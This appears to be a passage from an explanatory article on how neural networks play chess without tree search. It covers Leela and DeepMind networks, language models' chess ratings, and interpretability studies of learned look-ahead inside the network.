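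Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve this newer network by having it play against itself without search. The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. For comparison, *CHSM8* reports that a much weaker chess model, ChessLFM, gained about 310 points from a search to depth three, though each move took 30 times as long.

### Where networks without search go wrong

Ruoss and colleagues asked players of at least national master strength to review the DeepMind network's games. The players found an aggressive style with frequent sacrifices for long-term advantage. When the network lost to another program, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder. In one game it captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop, and White trapped the bishop by pushing a pawn to g4.

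Forced mates give a more exact measure, because the right answer is certain. Miłosz and colleagues tested the newer Leela network, without search, on mates of different lengths:

| Mate in | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Some of this decline is automatic, since the network has to choose correctly five times to complete a mate in five. But the first move is also harder to find in longer combinations. If the position after the first move of a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network finds that first move only 75 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure for a mate in two is 99 per cent. The Simons' procedure, by contrast, misses any mate that needs a quiet move, but examines only a few more positions when the line of checks is longer.

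Puzzle scores can also be a misleading measure of playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone, the share it solved rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Every puzzle contains a winning move, unlike most positions in a game, so a player who always expects a combination will make many unsound sacrifices.

Learned knowledge does well in some positions where search helps little. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a Leela network finding the only drawing move in a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely despite having less material. No search of ordinary depth reaches the end of such a game, so the program has to recognise that the stronger side cannot make progress.

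Unfamiliar positions are a more serious problem for a pattern theory. Chess960 starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 against programs in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) likewise describes the largest network as falling towards amateur level. Chess960 has the same tactics as ordinary chess, so a network that had learned only general principles should have lost much less strength. Human masters also play worse outside their own openings, by about 200 points in Bilalić's study of opening specialists, though that was a different kind of test.

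### Language models

General language models learn from text and are not designed for chess. Ruoss and colleagues gave one such model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct from 2023, the moves of the game so far in standard notation and had it continue. It reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess and solved 66.5 per cent of the puzzles, in both cases without writing out any reasoning.

Later models can reason at length in words before they answer, which would let them search by trying out moves and replies, but this did not make them strong players in 2025. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was rated only 758 against chess engines when run at its low reasoning setting. The 1,000-point gap between the two ratings does not show that reasoning made the play worse, because the ratings come from different tests and *LLM CHESS* also required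 the model to manage a conversation in which it chose what to do next. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) calls o3 the best reasoning model at chess because it won a 2025 exhibition tournament, and reports that no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. AI companies have released much stronger models since o3, so these results may be out of date.

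Training on chess seems to have mattered more than general ability. *CHSM8* rates Chess-GPT, a 51-million-parameter language model trained on chess moves, at 1873 against Stockfish. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) gave a small general model extra training on chess, after which it performed nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. To measure how much reasoning contributes, researchers would have to test one model on the same positions with its reasoning switched on and off.

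### Looking ahead inside the network

A program can play without building a search tree and still work out later moves inside its neural network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of this in a Leela network with 109 million parameters. The network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists in each of its 15 layers. After the last layer, the probability of a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store later moves in the lists for their squares.

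In one of their puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook mates on h4. The third ply of the solution therefore lands on h4. They used a method called activation patching to test whether the network relies on what it has stored there:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the correct first move.
2. Make a small change to the board that alters this network's choice but hardly affects a weaker network's, and run the network on the altered board.
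3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the numbers for one square with those from the altered board.
4. See how far the probability of the correct move falls.

A large fall means the network was using information stored on that square at that stage. As expected, the square that differs between the two boards matters most in the early layers, and the landing square of the first move matters most in the last layers. But in the middle layers, the landing square of the third ply becomes very important. On average, replacing its numbers at layer 10 is equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Replacing those of the most influential of the other 61 squares would cut it only to about 37 per cent.

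Jenner and colleagues also examined the network's attention heads, which carry information between squares. Each layer has 24 heads, and each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which control how much information passes from one square to the other. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third ply back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the weight for that pair to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, reduced the probability given to the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50 per cent to 18 per cent.

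Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. There are 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, the rook heads could carry the effects of a rook on h4 to the squares it would attack. When the researchers blocked this flow for the piece that moves on the third ply, the network's preference for the correct move fell by a similarly large amount in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

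Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the third ply from the network's internal values. It was right 92 per cent of the time. A probe trained the same way on a network with random weights was right 15 per cent of the time, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

These experiments show that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the first one, but not how often it does so. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In 83 per cent of those, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

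The results also do not show whether the network calculates the line or recalls it. A player who had learned the knight sacrifice and the rook mate as a single pattern would think of h4 without calculating. The piece-movement heads are the best evidence for calculation, because they suggest that the network derives what a rook on h4 would attack. But Jenner and colleagues do not claim to know what procedure the network uses, and they looked at only one line in each puzzle.

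*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies. The seventh seems to be near the limit, since a probe could read it from the trained network only slightly better than from a random one. Cruz also found puzzles with two promising lines in which disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other. This is closer to search than following a single line, though the effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle.

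In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues identified which internal features of the newer Leela network support each of its two top-ranked moves. The two sets of features overlapped by only 7 per cent on average. The network apparently processes its candidate moves in parallel, whereas a human player examines them one at a time and returns to them.

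### A mate in one that the network underrates

Lin and colleagues also found a position in which White can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, lower than the 35.8 per cent it gives a pawn capture on g7. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7 per cent. They think the network gives too much weight to White's defence, which includes the g2 pawn.

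The Simons' 1962 procedure would try the mate first, because it leaves Black no legal replies. The same network solves 99.9 per cent of mates in one, so such misses are rare. But a program that generated Black's replies would find none, whatever stood on g2.

### When the right move appears and then disappears

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied how the network's choice of move develops from layer to layer. They stopped the calculation after a given layer and passed that layer's output to the part of the network that produces the policy. They then had the resulting policies, one for each layer, play a tournament against each other.

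| Policy read after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Last layer (14) | 2268 |

More than half of the network's final rating comes from its last three layers. In one mate in two, for example, the solution is a knight sacrifice on g3 followed by mate on h6. The policy favors queen moves before the first layer, captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. All of these lose. The knight sacrifice ranks first only at the end.

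In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but falls lower in later layers. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 per cent of them, and in 68 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution.

A middle layer could land on the right move by luck, because the solutions are mostly checks and captures, which the middle layers favour. To rule this out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third ply's landing square still mattered, and a probe could read the third ply with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two that starts with a check on f1, the network's final output gives the correct move a probability of 5.8 per cent. Cutting the single link in layer 12 lowers that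 to 1.0 per cent, so the look-ahead was still supporting the move.

The researchers attribute this to a learned bias towards safe play in the late layers, which outweighs the look-ahead. To test this explanation, they altered the numbers at layer 13 so that reducing the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's choice of move. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Of the 10,000 general puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random alterations of the same size helped far less.

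This is good evidence that a preference for safety hides many of the solutions. The evidence that look-ahead had found them is less complete. In some of the forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead, the network still ranked the correct move first just before the last layer. Cutting the link in layer 12 displaced that move from first place in only 30 per cent of these. Look-ahead may use other routes, or simpler preferences for forcing moves may have produced many of the solutions. The gain on puzzles also does not mean that a bolder network would win more games, given what happened to Miłosz and colleagues' puzzle-trained copy.

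The network's preference for safe moves is probably sensible, since most sacrifices fail, but it can keep the network from choosing a better move, as the Einstellung effect does with human players.

Sandmann and colleagues also tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that Leela uses in training. On average, 93 per cent of the search's visits went to the correct move, so the network would have learned to play the solutions had these positions come up in training. With enough search, the complete engine still finds most of them.

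### Three meanings of "without search"

Chess researchers use the phrase "without search" for programs that build no tree of moves while they play. The phrase could also mean that the network does not look ahead internally, or that its training data was produced without search, and the networks differ on these points.

| Network | Tree while playing | Look-ahead inside the network | Search behind the training data |
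|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer | None, but it scores every legal move | Possible, not shown | Stockfish's search |
| Leela's policy | None | Yes, in selected tactical puzzles | Leela's own tree search |
| Maia-3 | None | Not shown | None by a program |

In the first sense, a neural network clearly can play expert chess without search. Leela's policy plays at roughly master strength from a single run of the network. The value-only versions are a borderline case because they generate every legal move and evaluate each resulting position, which is a full-width search one ply deep.

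In the second sense, the evidence from Leela points the other way. On hard tactical puzzles its network uses information about later moves, so its strength there does not come only from recognising what is on the board. Jenner and colleagues think that DeepMind's transformer, which is similar in design and strength, may also look ahead. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters and found that those with 8 or more layers solved about 80 per cent of a set of puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 layers solved at most 55 per cent. That would make sense if the network needs several steps to follow a line, but deeper networks are also better at many tasks that do not involve looking ahead.

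The claim is weakest in the third sense. DeepMind's transformer learned from 15.3 billion small searches by Stockfish. Leela's policy learned to predict which moves a tree search would visit most. In both cases the programmers used search in training instead of during the game. Miłosz and colleagues used self-play without search, but they started from Leela's trained network and penalised the new policy for abandoning moves that the old one rated highly.

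Maia-3 comes closest to an exception. Monroe and colleagues trained it, without engine scores, to predict the moves and results of blitz games between people on Lichess. *CHSM8* places it between 2230 and 2580 against Stockfish, so a network can reach expert strength or better without learning from a program's search. But the players it copied had looked ahead, if only for a few seconds at a time, and many had studied openings and combinations that others had worked out long before. A stricter test would start with random weights and let a network learn only from the results of its own games, choosing each move in a single run of the network.
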